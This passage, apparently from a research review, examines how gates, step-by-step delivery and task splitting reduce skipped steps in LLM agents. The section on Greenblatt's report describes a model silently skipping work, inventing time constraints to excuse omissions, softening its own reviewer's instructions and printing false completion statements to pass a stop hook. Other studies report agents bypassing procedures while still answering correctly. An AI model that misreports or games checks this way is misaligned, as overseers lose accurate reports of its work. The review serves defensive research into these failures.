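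Unlike code, a reviewer can judge whether the emails about missing receipts are polite, or whether the reasons for a policy verdict make sense. But it can also misjudge these things, and it may accept a confident account of work that the agent did not do.

### Checks on files and checks on actions

In an artefact check, code inspects files, records or logs instead of relying on the agent's account, as StateGate's validator does. The strength of the check depends on where those files come from. In the extraction stage, the agent writes the records, so the check confirms that 40 records exist, but not that they are accurate. The mail server's log is better evidence because the agent can add to it only by sending an email. Where possible, developers should therefore check traces left by tools rather than files written by the agent.

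An action precondition is checked earlier, when the agent tries to act. The company could program the email tool to refuse to send a request for a receipt unless the state file shows that the policy stage has passed and the claim is marked "no receipt". An agent that tried to email an employee too soon would get an error identifying the unmet condition. Preconditions are useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as sharing a patient's records. A precondition can block the sharing if the patient hasn't consented, while a gate at the end of the stage can report the breach only after it has happened.

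*ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes a system with this kind of control. The system tracks which procedures an agent is following and changes the active rules to match. It can intercept a forbidden tool call, rather than only advise the agent against it, in the agent's own software, in a proxy that the agent's traffic passes through, or in the toolkit used to build the agent. More than 2,200 software tests indicate that the components behave as designed, but they do not measure whether agents skip fewer steps.

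Preconditions are the hardest gates to evade for the steps they cover, but they cover only steps that must come before some other action, and they do not make the agent take that action. If the agent never tries to email anyone about a missing receipt, the email tool never applies its rule, and only the gate at the end of the stage will catch the omission.

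## Does it reduce skipped steps?

Researchers were trying to stop language models from skipping steps well before today's agents. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) distinguished missing-step errors from calculation errors and misunderstandings of the question, and proposed telling the model to plan first to address the missing steps. A longer version of the prompt also targeted calculation errors. On ten datasets, GPT-3 did better with the planning prompts than with "Let's think step by step", and on mathematics it did about as well as with eight worked examples.

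Those results are counts of correct answers. In word problems, that is a reasonable substitute for counting skipped steps, because leaving out a step usually makes the answer wrong. But it is a poor substitute when testing agents, which can skip a step and still get a perfect score, as Sharma and colleagues found.

Most studies of agents report only how many tasks the agent solved. Gating can raise that number without reducing skipping, for example when a failed check gives the agent a second chance at a step it did badly. It can also reduce skipping without raising the number, if the agent would have guessed the right answer even after skipping steps. Skipped steps therefore have to be measured separately from solved tasks, and few experiments make that possible.

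### The same procedure, whole or one step at a time

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to counting skipped steps. It used SOP-Bench, a collection of written business procedures with simulated tools and known correct answers. The agent either had the whole procedure in its prompt or received it one step at a time from a server, which waited for the agent to report a result before releasing the next step. The wording of the procedure was the same in both conditions. The experiment included 15,475 trials across four open-weight models, from the small Ministral 3 8B to Kimi K2.5.

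Schabert and Peters use tool logs to check which of the prescribed tools each agent called. They count a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the tools expected for that task. Every model improved on this measure when it received one step at a time instead of the whole procedure in the prompt. The share of runs that followed the procedure rose from between 76% and 95%, depending on the model, to between 95% and 99%. Ministral gained the most, from 76% to 95%.

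Requiring only half of the expected tools is lenient, though, because an agent that calls five out of ten has skipped five steps and still counts as following the procedure. When the researchers required every expected tool, the result reversed for two of the larger models. GLM 5 fell from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%.

Part of that fall may come from how they chose the expected tools. In two domains with branching procedures, they expected the tools that most of the correct whole-prompt runs had called, which favours the whole-prompt condition. Another, simpler explanation is that the server relies on the agent's own report and never checks whether it did the step. If a step requires three tool calls, the agent can make two, write up a result and receive the next instruction.

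One-step delivery clearly reduced one kind of skipping, in which the agent ignores most of the procedure and answers anyway. With the whole procedure in the prompt, between 2.1% and 4.5% of all runs reached a correct answer after calling fewer than half the expected tools. With single steps, this fell to 0.2% or 0.3%. The problem was far worse in one domain, modelled on the checks companies run on business customers. There, 31% to 49% of correct answers came from runs that had bypassed the procedure, including 48% of those from Kimi, the strongest of the four models. One-step delivery cut this to 0% to 8%.

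The effect on the number of tasks solved was mixed. Ministral's rate of correct answers backed by tool calls rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the three larger models became slightly less accurate overall, by 2.5 to 4.7 points. An agent that sees only the current step can't look ahead or notice a mistake in the procedure, and this can hurt a larger model more.

A side experiment with DeepSeek V3.2 shows that a model can solve more tasks while also bypassing the procedure more often. The model solved 61% of the tasks when given the procedures in their original wording. Schabert and Peters then rewrote the procedures with explicit "MUST" instructions, exact tool names, decision thresholds and directions for unusual cases. Success rose to 83%, but the share of correct answers that bypassed the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. The more precise text apparently gave the model enough information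 to infer an answer without looking anything up. Releasing the rewritten procedure one step at a time reduced bypassing to 0.2% and success to 78%. A company that looked only at accuracy would therefore give the model the whole rewritten procedure at once, despite the increase in skipping.

Two features of the study may have helped the one-step condition. The researchers found faults in the procedures by reading the records that one-step delivery produces, and they had no equivalent way to debug the whole-prompt version. They also checked only the names of the tools an agent called, so a call in the wrong order or with the wrong details still counted.

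### Showing the agent its progress or enforcing it

A gate needs a record of what the agent has done. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how much it matters whether the agent only sees that record or must obey it. Their agent manages a simulated procurement project. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one midway, mentions finished steps again and occasionally orders one redone. The agent must carry out each available step once and decline the others. An episode succeeds only if the agent makes no mistakes.

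With only the conversation to work from, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of episodes. When the researchers showed it an accurate checklist every turn, it succeeded in 55%. Replacing the checklist with a single line with what the record implied for the current request, such as "blocked" or "execute now", raised this to 84%. With a gate that also refused forbidden actions, it reached 98%.

The checklist's weakness is surprising, since it contained everything the agent needed. In one episode, it showed that the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate. When the user mentioned the certificate again, the agent acknowledged that the step was marked as done but repeated it. Agents did better with a list they wrote themselves, even though nobody checked it, than with the accurate one they were shown.

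All these figures come from runs in which the model did not reason before each turn. When it did reason, the differences shrank, and the difference between the directives and the gate was no longer significant. Agents that already reason between actions may therefore gain less from enforcement than the jump from 38% to 98% suggests.

Skipped steps account for only some of the mistakes in this test. Zhang and colleagues distinguish six kinds, including "premature" execution, when the agent acts before an earlier step is complete, and "omission", when it fails to carry out a step that is available. Like any action precondition, the gate can block a premature action but can't prevent an omission. With the gate in place, only about 2% of episodes contained any mistake, so omissions must have been rare. But the agent had little opportunity to forget a step because the user requested each one during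 the conversation, which wouldn't happen if the agent were working through forty expense claims alone.

The 98% also reflects the gate more than the agent. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a program with no memory, which attempts everything the user asks for, would score at least 99% behind the same gate. A correct gate therefore stops an agent from acting out of order almost regardless of which agent it is, but this result is not evidence that a gate makes an agent more thorough.

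The benefit also depends on whether the agent was already breaking the rules. A similar gate, which the researchers built from the airline policy in τ²-bench, raised the large Qwen model's success rate from 39% to 54% but did not help a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On a different benchmark, the system had to judge from free text whether a task was due, and the smaller model did worse when that judgement was enforced than when it had only the conversation.

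### Refusing an unfinished job

Some agents fail by stopping too soon, and language models small enough to run on a laptop are especially prone to this. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for these models. When the model reports that it has finished, the harness can reject the report if the model has done no work, the task's own tests fail, the closing summary does not match the files, or the plan still has unfinished items. The harness also reminds the model to update its to-do list and shows it the original task again.

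Wang and Huang switched these controls off in stages on 18 tasks that were not used to design them. They ran each task three times in each set-up, for 162 runs, using gemma4:e2b, a model with about two billion parameters. A script scored the model's output files from 0 to 1.

The average score was 0.861 with all the controls on and 0.755 without the four grounds for refusal. Removing the to-do reminder as well, so that the model only saw the task text again, lowered the score to 0.710. Together, the two removals lowered the score by 0.152, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.064 to 0.246. The reminder accounted for 0.045 of this, a difference small enough to be chance.

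This is the best-controlled evidence that refusing unfinished work improves the result, because the model, prompt and tools stayed the same. But the scores don't measure skipped steps separately. A report can score badly because the model left out a section or wrote it badly, and a refusal might help with either. The checks also run only when the model tries to finish, so they form one gate at the end of the job rather than a gate after each sub-task.

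In a separate comparison, Wang and Huang ran an earlier version of Mingbird and three other harnesses on 18 tasks with four models, for 72 runs per harness. Mingbird refused at least one attempt to finish in 40 of its runs. Of those 40, 20 eventually produced every required file, and 36 earned at least half credit. A refusal therefore often leads to more work, but it does not guarantee that the agent completes the task.

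Only 4 of Mingbird's 72 runs stopped short, which Wang and Huang define as scoring below half without crashing. The other three harnesses had 23, 32 and 44 such runs. In one of these harnesses, 21 runs ended without the model calling any tools. The three harnesses also differ from Mingbird in their prompts, tools and handling of context, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the gate.

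Adding an instruction to the prompt, a simpler alternative to gating, made little difference. Wang and Huang reran the 18 held-out tasks on all four harnesses with an added instruction to reread the task, verify every required file and continue if anything was missing. Mingbird's score fell from 0.845 to 0.801, another harness's score fell by about the same amount, and a third's rose from 0.254 to 0.308. None of the gaps between Mingbird and the other harnesses changed significantly.

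They conclude that the instruction is no substitute for the check, but the experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest. Each task ran only once with the instruction, and for one rival the confidence interval on the change in its gap runs from -0.328 to +0.096, which doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. The fourth harness scored 0.029 with and without the instruction, so it had a more basic problem. A better test would add the instruction to Mingbird with the refusals turned off.

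### Splitting and checking together

The largest reported gains come from systems that divide the work and check each piece. In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) gave agents a procedure structured as a tree of sub-tasks. To book a trip, for example, the agent must understand the request, then choose an outbound flight, a return flight and somewhere to stay. Choosing a flight divides further into learning how the search tool works and writing the chosen flight in a notes file. When the agent judges a sub-task complete, a separate model call checks its files against a stated condition, and the agent can move on only if the check passes.

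On 43 travel requests, GPT-oss 120b never found a correct outbound flight without the tree. With a tree written by a person, it found one in 81% of cases, chose both flights correctly in 60% and completed the whole booking in 40%. The tree raised Nemotron 70b's success rate from 2% to 54% on the outbound flight and from zero to 12% on the whole booking. On block-stacking puzzles, GPT-oss 120b's success rate with the tree stayed at 70% as the puzzles got harder, but fell below 5% without it.

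Looping may help explain the baseline of zero. Hsiao and colleagues found that GPT-oss 120b could get stuck alternately rereading the request and the specification, without taking notes, until it ran out of turns. For problems such as the block puzzle, they could reduce the looping by adding to the goal that the agent should have notes on both documents. The agent did skip a step by not taking notes, but a slightly longer prompt could fix that without splitting the work.

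GPT-oss 120b skipped steps in another way when asked to name a dish that could be made from a list of ingredients. It had tools for looking up dishes and ingredients, but without the tree it tended to answer straight away, and it was always wrong. With the tree it was right in 25% of cases. The researchers describe this shortcut but do not count how often it happened with or without the tree.

The experiment changes three things at once. The tree gives the agent the steps to take, narrows its attention to one of them and adds a check after each. A model also checked the work of the agent without a tree against the end condition, so the experiment compares many gates with one. Giving the agent the steps may account for much of the gain, since BABA-Bench produced very large improvements just by giving agents a correct route. Trees written by Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved results, though less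 consistently than those written by people.

Hsiao and colleagues also state that splitting a job helps when the probabilities of completing each sub-task, multiplied together, exceed the probability of completing the undivided job. If an agent completes a whole job 40% of the time and a developer divides it into four sub-tasks, the agent must complete each one more than about 80% of the time, because 0.8⁴ is roughly 0.41. The researchers expect shorter, more focused prompts to make the sub-tasks reliable enough, but they did not test this separately from the rest of the system.

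Huang and colleagues compared different kinds of gate more directly when they tested their gating framework, StateGate. They used four set-ups to audit the same software, which contained a hidden flaw that let a user bypass authentication. The first gave the agent one long prompt. The second used LangGraph to arrange the work into stages. The third added gates between the stages but let the agent report whether it had finished each stage. The fourth was StateGate, which checks files instead of relying on the agent's report.

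| | One long prompt | Stages only | Stages with self-reported gates | StateGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels reached, out of 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Source files produced | 6 | 0 | 25,232 | 178 |
| Source files analysed | 6 | 0 | 19 | 178 |
| Time in minutes | 34.7 | 55.1 | 79.8 | 66.5 |
| Found the flaw | No | No | No | Yes |

The five levels measure how close each set-up came to the flaw. The first requires only that the faulty component exist in the software, so every set-up reaches it automatically. For the other four, the agent must extract the component, convert it into readable source code, open it during the analysis and follow its logic to the flaw. With stages but no gates, the agent completed none of these four steps and did worse than with the single long prompt.

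The third column shows that the agent produced over 25,000 files but analysed only 19 of them, or less than 0.1%. A gate that counted only the files produced would have passed this run, even though the agent skipped nearly all of the analysis the files were produced for. StateGate analysed every file it produced, but it produced only 178, less than 1% of the number in the third set-up. Its full coverage therefore depends on a small selection, which happened to include the faulty component.

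This test is little more than an illustration. It used one target with one flaw, and Huang and colleagues give one set of figures for each set-up, without mentioning repeated runs or naming the model. Agents vary from run to run, so the agent with the single long prompt might have found the flaw on another attempt. StateGate also differs from the other set-ups in its shortened prompts, separate agents and restricted tools, as well as its gates. The researchers have postponed a test of the prompt changes, and they report no test that removes only the gates.

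They also argue mathematically that gating makes compliance independent of context length. For rules in the prompt, they multiply the probabilities of following each rule, so the chance of following them all falls as the list gets longer. They assume that each probability also falls as the context grows. If code enforces *m* rules instead, they give the chance of following all of them as (1 - δ)ᵐ, where δ is the probability that a single judgement fails, so compliance is certain if δ is zero.

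The formula doesn't account for the agent's behavior. Huang and colleagues define compliance as the chance that one run completes every required transition, but an agent can fail the same gate until its retries run out. Even a perfect gate, which blocks every run that doesn't satisfy its check, can't guarantee that any run will get past it.

### Greenblatt's successive controls

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 report for Redwood Research describes the results of adding one control after another to the same kind of work. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 large jobs with loosely specified goals, often in systems that ran for a long time without a person involved. In one job, he asked it to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations, and it skipped substantial parts without saying so.

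He gave the model a document with strong instructions to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping early, but the model often did not follow them.

Greenblatt found that an exit checklist, which made the model review whether it had followed its instructions, helped somewhat. This fits his observation that the model, if simply asked whether it had completed everything, would usually answer right away that it had not. But the model would go through part of the checklist, fix a few problems and skim the rest. Greenblatt had to make it restart from the top after making fixes, which took repeated, forceful prompting.

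Requiring the model to call in a reviewer helped further. But when the reviewer found something missing, the model would justify the omission by citing time constraints that did not exist or listing the missing work as future work, and this often satisfied the reviewer. Greenblatt also found that when models wrote the reviewer's instructions themselves, the instructions sometimes called for a less critical review.

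He then added a stop hook that let the agent exit only after it printed a set statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and the checklist. The hook could not check whether the statement was true. Without the hook, the model did not follow the checklist properly. With it, the model did better but sometimes printed the statement when it was false.

The last addition was an outer planning agent that split the work into smaller tasks and reviewed what the worker had done. If anything was missing, the planner created a new task for it rather than trying to get the original worker to go back. Greenblatt says that splitting the work kept the model focused and made it more likely to finish. He often had success using a reviewer and then a new worker with an empty context window.

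Greenblatt's final system mostly solved the problem, though it was slower and produced bloated work, and workers still sometimes fooled reviewers. The best setup also depended on the model. Opus 4.6 left far fewer jobs badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mainly to its much larger context window. With this model, the thorough checklist did more harm than good because the model spent too long on it, but without a checklist it still skipped parts of the job. He settled on a shorter checklist, with separate checks in the outer system.

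Greenblatt's account describes how agents got around each control in more detail than any of the experiments, but it gives no counts. He added the later controls on top of the earlier ones, so nobody can tell how well the planner would have worked without the checklist and the hook. He says his jobs were unusually large and hard to check, and that people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming should see much less of the problem. He gave about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year.

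### Splitting alone, gating alone, or both?

There is fairly good evidence that splitting alone stops agents from bypassing a procedure altogether. Schabert and Peters found this effect in all four models, with the same instructions in both conditions. The evidence that splitting stops agents from missing individual steps is weak and mixed. In OverclaimBench, requiring agents to delegate increased the share of reviews that covered every file. But in *One Step at a Time*, two of the larger models called the full set of expected tools less often when they received one step at a time. Small models seem to benefit more, perhaps because they struggle to keep track of a long procedure.

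The evidence for gating alone is stronger for some types of skipping than for others. A gate on actions can reliably stop an agent from jumping ahead if the gate's record and rules are correct. This follows from how the gate works, and the experiment by Zhang and colleagues mainly confirms it. The evidence that gating reduces omissions comes largely from Mingbird's finish checks. That comparison is well controlled, but it covers one very small model and measures the quality of the files. Assuming the same gain for a frontier model would be risky, because a frontier model makes different mistakes and is better able to satisfy a check without doing the work.

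Combining sub-tasks with gates has produced the most impressive results, but with the weakest controls. It probably reduces skipping, since short sub-tasks make omissions easier to identify and a gate gives the agent a reason to go back. Greenblatt's experience suggests this, as do Hsiao and colleagues' experiments, in which agents stopped bypassing their tools. But neither source includes a count of the steps that agents omitted with and without the system, so we don't know how large the reduction is or how much of it comes from the splitting.

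Testing this would require giving the same agent the same procedure, either whole or split, with and without checks on the tool log. Schabert and Peters already have two of these four set-ups. To add the checks, their server would only need to check the log before releasing the next step, instead of relying on the agent's claim that it finished the last one.

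## How finely should the work be divided?

Most experiments on gating compare a whole job with a split one, but a developer who splits a job also has to choose the plan's granularity, meaning how much work goes into each sub-task. The expense review could have four sub-tasks (one for each stage), 40 (one for each claim) or 240 (one for each comparison of a claim with a rule). If a sub-task is too large, the agent can skip steps inside it. Making sub-tasks too small adds hand-overs and requires the agent to stop at points where it may not reliably stop.

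### Too large or too small

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, shows how much of a large task agents can leave undone. The agent receives a goal a few sentences long, which the test divides into an average of 9.2 sub-goals so that human annotators can follow the agent's progress. Agents completed 65.3% of the sub-goals and never attempted 23.1%, which is two thirds of those they didn't complete. Some of the unattempted sub-goals may not be skipped steps, because the agent may have got stuck on something earlier.

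Instructions also interfere with one another when a single prompt contains many of them. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 writing rules at once, such as words to include and a required number of paragraphs. By 80 rules, no response followed them all. Even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 less than 2% of the time. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its rules concern the form of a text rather than steps in a job.

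How much splitting helps depends on the job. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), which tests agents on phone tasks, removing the splitting step lowered success by 26.1 percentage points on one set of 90 tasks. Splitting made no significant difference on short tasks that fit on a single screen. *LAGO* (2026) reports that its system solved only four fewer tasks out of 50 without splitting. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every problem in a set of three-step arithmetic problems whether or not it split them up.

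Splitting the work too finely also has risks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which gave each model call a single step, points out that every extra call is another place the process could fail. Each hand-over can also lose information, such as a suspicion that two claims describe the same dinner.

### A ceiling on success

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, set out a mathematical account of this trade-off. They call a run recoverable if, at the end of a stage, some continuation of the plan can still reach the right answer. For a plan with *T* stages, the chance of success is then

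P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T

where each *p* is the chance that the run is still recoverable after that stage, given that it was recoverable before. Hsiao and colleagues' condition for when splitting helps has the same form, but it requires the agent to complete every sub-task. A recoverable run can contain a mistake, as long as a later stage can still correct it.

Wang and colleagues then derive an upper limit on success:

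P(success) ≤ exp( −Σ [ η + (ρ − log *M*)₊ ] )

The sum runs over the stages, and each stage has its own η, ρ and *M*. The small plus sign means a negative value in the brackets counts as zero.

The first term, η, is the fixed loss from crossing a stage boundary, however sensible the boundary is. If η is 0.05 for every stage, five stages limit success to 78% and twenty limit it to 37%.

The second term, ρ, penalizes a mismatch between the progress the stage requires and the progress the agent can control. Wang and colleagues take the gap between the required amount and the nearest amount the agent can reliably deliver, subtract the stage's tolerance, square the result, and divide it by twice the variance of the agent's progress. If the gap is within the tolerance, the penalty is zero. A more erratic agent gets a smaller penalty for the same gap because it is more likely to hit the target by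 luck.

The third term reduces the penalty. *M* is the number of low-level steps the agent may take within the stage, each of which gives it another chance to land in the right place. Wang and colleagues call this a retry budget, but it differs from the retries in StateGate, which repeat a whole stage. Doubling *M* subtracts only about 0.7 from the penalty. The extra steps also let the agent get further, which can make up for a stage being slightly too large, but they don't help if the stage is smaller than the agent's smallest step.

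Because this is an upper limit, it can show that a plan will do badly but not that it will do well. If no stage has a mismatch, only the fixed penalty for each stage remains, so the limit is highest for the plan with the fewest stages. The theory therefore supports using the largest stages the agent can handle, rather than making each stage as easy as possible.

### Reaching 100 in stages

A toy task illustrates the mismatch. A simulated agent, with no language model, draws random numbers to reach a total of 100. The harness divides this total into *K* equal targets, one per stage. The agent starts each stage from zero and adds up its draws. It passes once its total is within 2 of the target, and fails if it overshoots or uses four draws without passing. Wang and colleagues tested three agents: Small, which draws whole numbers from 4 to 8 (average 6), Medium (average 8) and Large (average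 10).

In their simulations, each agent did best at a different *K*. For the Small agent, the settings imply these approximate figures:

| Stages (*K*) | Target in each stage | Chance of passing one stage | Chance of passing all stages | Average total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4 | 25 | 69% | 22% | 99 |
| 5 | 20 | 83% | 39% | 99 |
| 10 | 10 | 71% | 3% | 105 |
| 20 | 5 | 90% | 12% | 116 |

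Two stages cannot work because four draws add up to at most 32. Five stages work fairly well because three or four draws usually land near 20. Ten stages do much worse because one draw is usually too small and two average 12, at the edge of what the stage accepts. With twenty stages, the agent passes each stage more often than with five, but it has to pass twenty of them. How easy a target is to hit depends on how close it is to a whole number of the agent's natural steps, so a smaller target isn't necessarily easier.

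The last column shows how small accepted errors add up. With twenty stages, each gate accepts any total from 3 to 7, and the agent's accepted totals average 5.8 instead of 5. A run that passes every gate ends at about 116 instead of 100, an error eight times the tolerance of each gate. In the worst case, the final total is off by 10 with five stages and by 40 with twenty. Wang and colleagues count these runs as passes and report the final error separately, so the toy pass rate doesn't quite measure the success their theorem describes.

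The errors accumulate because every stage starts again from zero. If the gates checked the total since the start of the job, at 5, 10, 15 and so on, an overshoot in one stage would count against the next, and no run could pass the last gate with an error above 2. A real harness can similarly compare the work with both the original request and the previous stage's output. In the expense review, for instance, the report gate checks for all 40 claims on the original list.

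Loosening the gates makes the problem worse. Suppose each of ten stages has a target of 10 and a tolerance of 10. One draw of 6 now passes a stage, so the Small agent gets through all ten gates with a total of about 60, having left out two fifths of the work. Wang and colleagues also found that with a looser tolerance, more runs passed but the final error could grow. Allowing more draws helped at first but soon stopped making a difference.

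### Six steps on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues also tested granularity on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of jobs that agents carry out from a command line. One model, Qwen3.5-plus, wrote ten plans for each job, ranging from one step to ten, and another, GLM-5, attempted the job with each plan. The pass rate rose with plan length up to six steps, then declined.

The evidence for a peak at exactly six is weak. The researchers chose 36 jobs, mostly of moderate difficulty for GLM-5, and dropped four that failed with every plan. Dropping these doesn't move the peak, because they would have lowered every point by the same proportion. But GLM-5 attempted each remaining job only once with each plan, so each point comes from at most 32 runs. With a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. Using the same jobs for every plan reduces the noise in comparisons between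 points, but another set of runs could easily put the peak at five or seven.

The experiment also had no gates between steps. GLM-5 saw the whole plan in its prompt and could jump ahead. The results are therefore about how detailed a plan to give an agent, which is a related but different question from how finely to divide gated work. GLM-5 may also have done worse with plans of more than six steps because the plans were wrong, rather than because their steps were too small. Qwen3.5-plus wrote the plans from the job description alone, so a longer plan forced it to guess more about files it hadn't seen.

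### Where the boundary falls

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, ran a better-controlled test, with code that checked the result of each sub-task. Working out the value-added tax on a sale, often between two countries, took five decisions: how to classify the goods, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether an exemption applies, and whether the supplier or the customer accounts for the tax. Santos divided these decisions among one, two, three or five workers, all instances of the same low-cost model, and kept the tools, checks and order of decisions the same. Each arrangement handled 40 invented cases five times, for 200 runs.

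| | 1 worker | 2 workers | 3 workers | 5 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 72% | 83% | 83% | 77% |
| Incorrect runs | 56 | 34 | 34 | 46 |
| First error in choosing the country | 23 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| First error in the last decision | 33 | 19 | 17 | 39 |
| Typical time in seconds | 12.1 | 15.8 | 16.7 | 18.4 |

When one worker did the whole task, it often chose the wrong country. Most of these errors disappeared when a worker handled only that choice, or only that choice and the classification. With five workers, the errors occurred at the end of the process instead, where the last worker had to combine four records it hadn't written.

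Splitting the job between two workers worked as well as splitting it among three. The two arrangements differ only in whether one worker handles both of the first two decisions, and both separate working out the facts from applying the tax treatment. This suggests that the location of a boundary can matter more than the number of boundaries, and Santos proposes putting one between the facts and the tax treatment for jobs like this.

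The advantage of the middle arrangements could still be due to chance. Two workers beat five by 6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to +12.5, and none of the four main comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The study also measured correct answers rather than skipped steps.

Repeating a large piece of work under a check may sometimes help as much as dividing it. When Santos forced the single worker to time out and start again, its accuracy unexpectedly rose to 88%, the highest in the study. Santos attributes this to the worker redoing the whole job several times, with the checks filtering out some of the bad attempts. This approach used almost three times as many tokens as a normal run. The finding was exploratory and came from a small study.

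### When to stop adding stages

An agent can do better with a plan that covers only part of the job. Wang and colleagues wrote a ten-step plan for a Terminal-Bench job that involved designing a scheduler to group language model requests into batches. When they gave the agent only the first three steps (read the inputs, identify feasible sizes and select shared shapes), it planned the rest itself and finished. With all ten steps, it kept revising its intermediate decisions and did not finish. They call the shorter version a partial harness.

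This is one job, and they don't state how many runs they made. In the leaderboard figures they used to choose jobs, GLM-5 solves this one 80% of the time, so a capable agent can usually solve it without a ten-step plan. The case shows that a detailed plan can hinder an agent, but not how often this happens.

Under their rule, a designer should add a guided stage only if leaving the agent less to do alone raises the chance of success by more than the stage's own risk of failure lowers it. Suppose each stage covers a fifth of the job and the agent completes any guided stage 90% of the time. Working alone, it finishes the entire job 50% of the time. After being guided through one, two, three or four fifths, it finishes the rest alone 62%, 74%, 84% or 93% of the time. With three guided stages, its overall success rate is 61% (0.9³ × 0.84). With all five, the rate falls to 59% (0.9⁵).

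They predict from this rule that stronger agents need fewer guided stages, because a stronger agent gains less from a shorter remainder. This held in the toy task, although "stronger" there meant only that the agent took larger steps. The prediction also fits Greenblatt's experience that a shorter checklist worked better with Opus 4.6, and some developers have removed stages altogether for newer models.

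But the prediction doesn't follow from the theorem unless the stronger agent gains less from every stage. Suppose each guided stage covers a fifth of the job, and two agents both complete it 75% of the time. Without guidance, the weaker agent completes each fifth 80% of the time. It should work without guidance, because one guided stage would lower its chance of finishing the job from 33% to 31%. The stronger agent, without guidance, finishes the whole job 40% of the time, the last four fifths 65% of the time, and the last three fifths every time. It should have more guidance than the weaker agent, because two guided stages raise its chance of finishing the job to 56% by getting it to a point from which it never fails.

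The rule is also based only on whether the final result is right. When a job has required steps, a partial plan leaves every step after its end without a gate. An agent guided through extracting expense claims and then left alone might produce a correct report without ever asking for the missing receipts. A required step still needs a gate even if skipping it wouldn't change the result.

### How well the theory fits real agents

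The theory treats progress as a single number, which suits extracting 40 claims better than finding a bug, where an hour of work may only rule out one cause. It also treats doing too much the same as doing too little. An agent that extracts twelve claims when asked for ten has usually done no harm, but one that emails employees before checking the policy may have. The risk from very small stages is therefore greatest when working past the end of a stage does damage or when a gate rejects extra work.

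The stopping rule also assumes that every guided stage is equally reliable, that the agent's chance of finishing alone depends only on how much work is left, and that adding later stages doesn't change how the agent handles earlier ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions can fail, and recommend comparing different plan lengths directly when they do. The last assumption probably fails in their own Terminal-Bench experiment, since a longer plan changes the prompt from the first step. It should hold better in a design like StateGate, where the agent sees only the instructions for the current stage. The theory is most useful for explaining why more stages can hurt. Nobody has measured its quantities for a real agent, so designers can't use it to choose the number of stages.

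### Finding the right size by trial

*Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) describes two ways to search for a suitable sub-task size. A designer can start with the whole job and keep splitting the parts that the model handles unreliably, or start with the smallest pieces and combine them. Sypherd and Belle suggest that combining may be easier, and warn that the smallest pieces aren't always best, since some studies found that models did better with several tasks in one prompt. The paper is a survey and did not test either method.

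The number of steps is only a rough guide to how demanding a sub-task is. In *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks and compared four measures of an instruction's size. The best was "width", the number of facts an agent has to keep track of at once. Walking to a rag has a width of one, while soaking it has a width of three, because the agent must be holding the rag, it must be at the sink, and the tap must be on. Greater width was consistently but modestly associated with lower success. Counts of words, objects and actions gave inconsistent results.

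Their agents did worst with instructions of medium detail, the opposite of the pattern in the VAT and Terminal-Bench experiments. They link the better results under broad instructions to the agents having learned to rely on what they saw and largely ignore the text. This finding may not apply to a general-purpose model following a written procedure, but it is a reason not to assume that medium-sized sub-tasks are always best.

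Width also helps distinguish two ways of dividing the expense review. Dividing it into extraction, policy checks, emails and a report reduces what the agent must keep in mind at once. Dividing the extraction into batches of ten claims makes each run shorter but hardly changes its width, because the agent already handles one claim at a time. Designers should probably try splitting the review by type of work if the agent gets confused, and batching the claims if it stops after 30.

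To choose a batch size, the company could run the extraction on a set of past claims in batches of 40, 20, 10 and 5. It should count unopened claims and missing records after the agent's first attempt, because a strict gate with enough retries can make every batch size look good. It should also put some duplicate claims in different batches to measure what the agent loses at the hand-overs. The best choice is the largest batch in which the agent rarely skips anything.

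Such a trial needs more runs than most designers would expect. Santos estimates that confirming differences like those in the VAT study would take about 90 cases, more than twice as many as the study used. If the original sub-tasks are far too large, the differences can be larger and a smaller trial may be enough. The result also applies only to the model tested, so a new model needs a new trial, including one run with the work undivided.

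## What happens when the fixed sequence does not fit the task?

Even when its sub-tasks are the right size, the company's plan for its expense claims (extract the details, check them against policy, request missing receipts, report) can fail to fit the job in four ways. It can lack a step, such as comparing the claims with last month's to find duplicates. Its steps can be in the wrong order for the case at hand. For example, if thirty receipts are missing and the report is due tomorrow, the agent should request the receipts before it checks the claims against policy. New information can make a step unnecessary, as when an employee sends in a receipt before the agent has asked for it. Finally, the finance manager can change the job midway by cancelling the check on one claim or ordering a second check on another.

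An agent without gates can adapt to any of these situations, though it may do so badly, while a gated agent can adapt only as far as its gates allow. For example, when the employee's receipt arrives early, the gate still requires one email for every record marked "no receipt", so the agent must either send a pointless email or fail the stage.

### A step missing from the list

Gates cannot catch a step that nobody listed, and they make the omission harder to notice later. A manager who sees that all four gates passed has less reason to wonder what was left out than one reading a report from an agent without gates.

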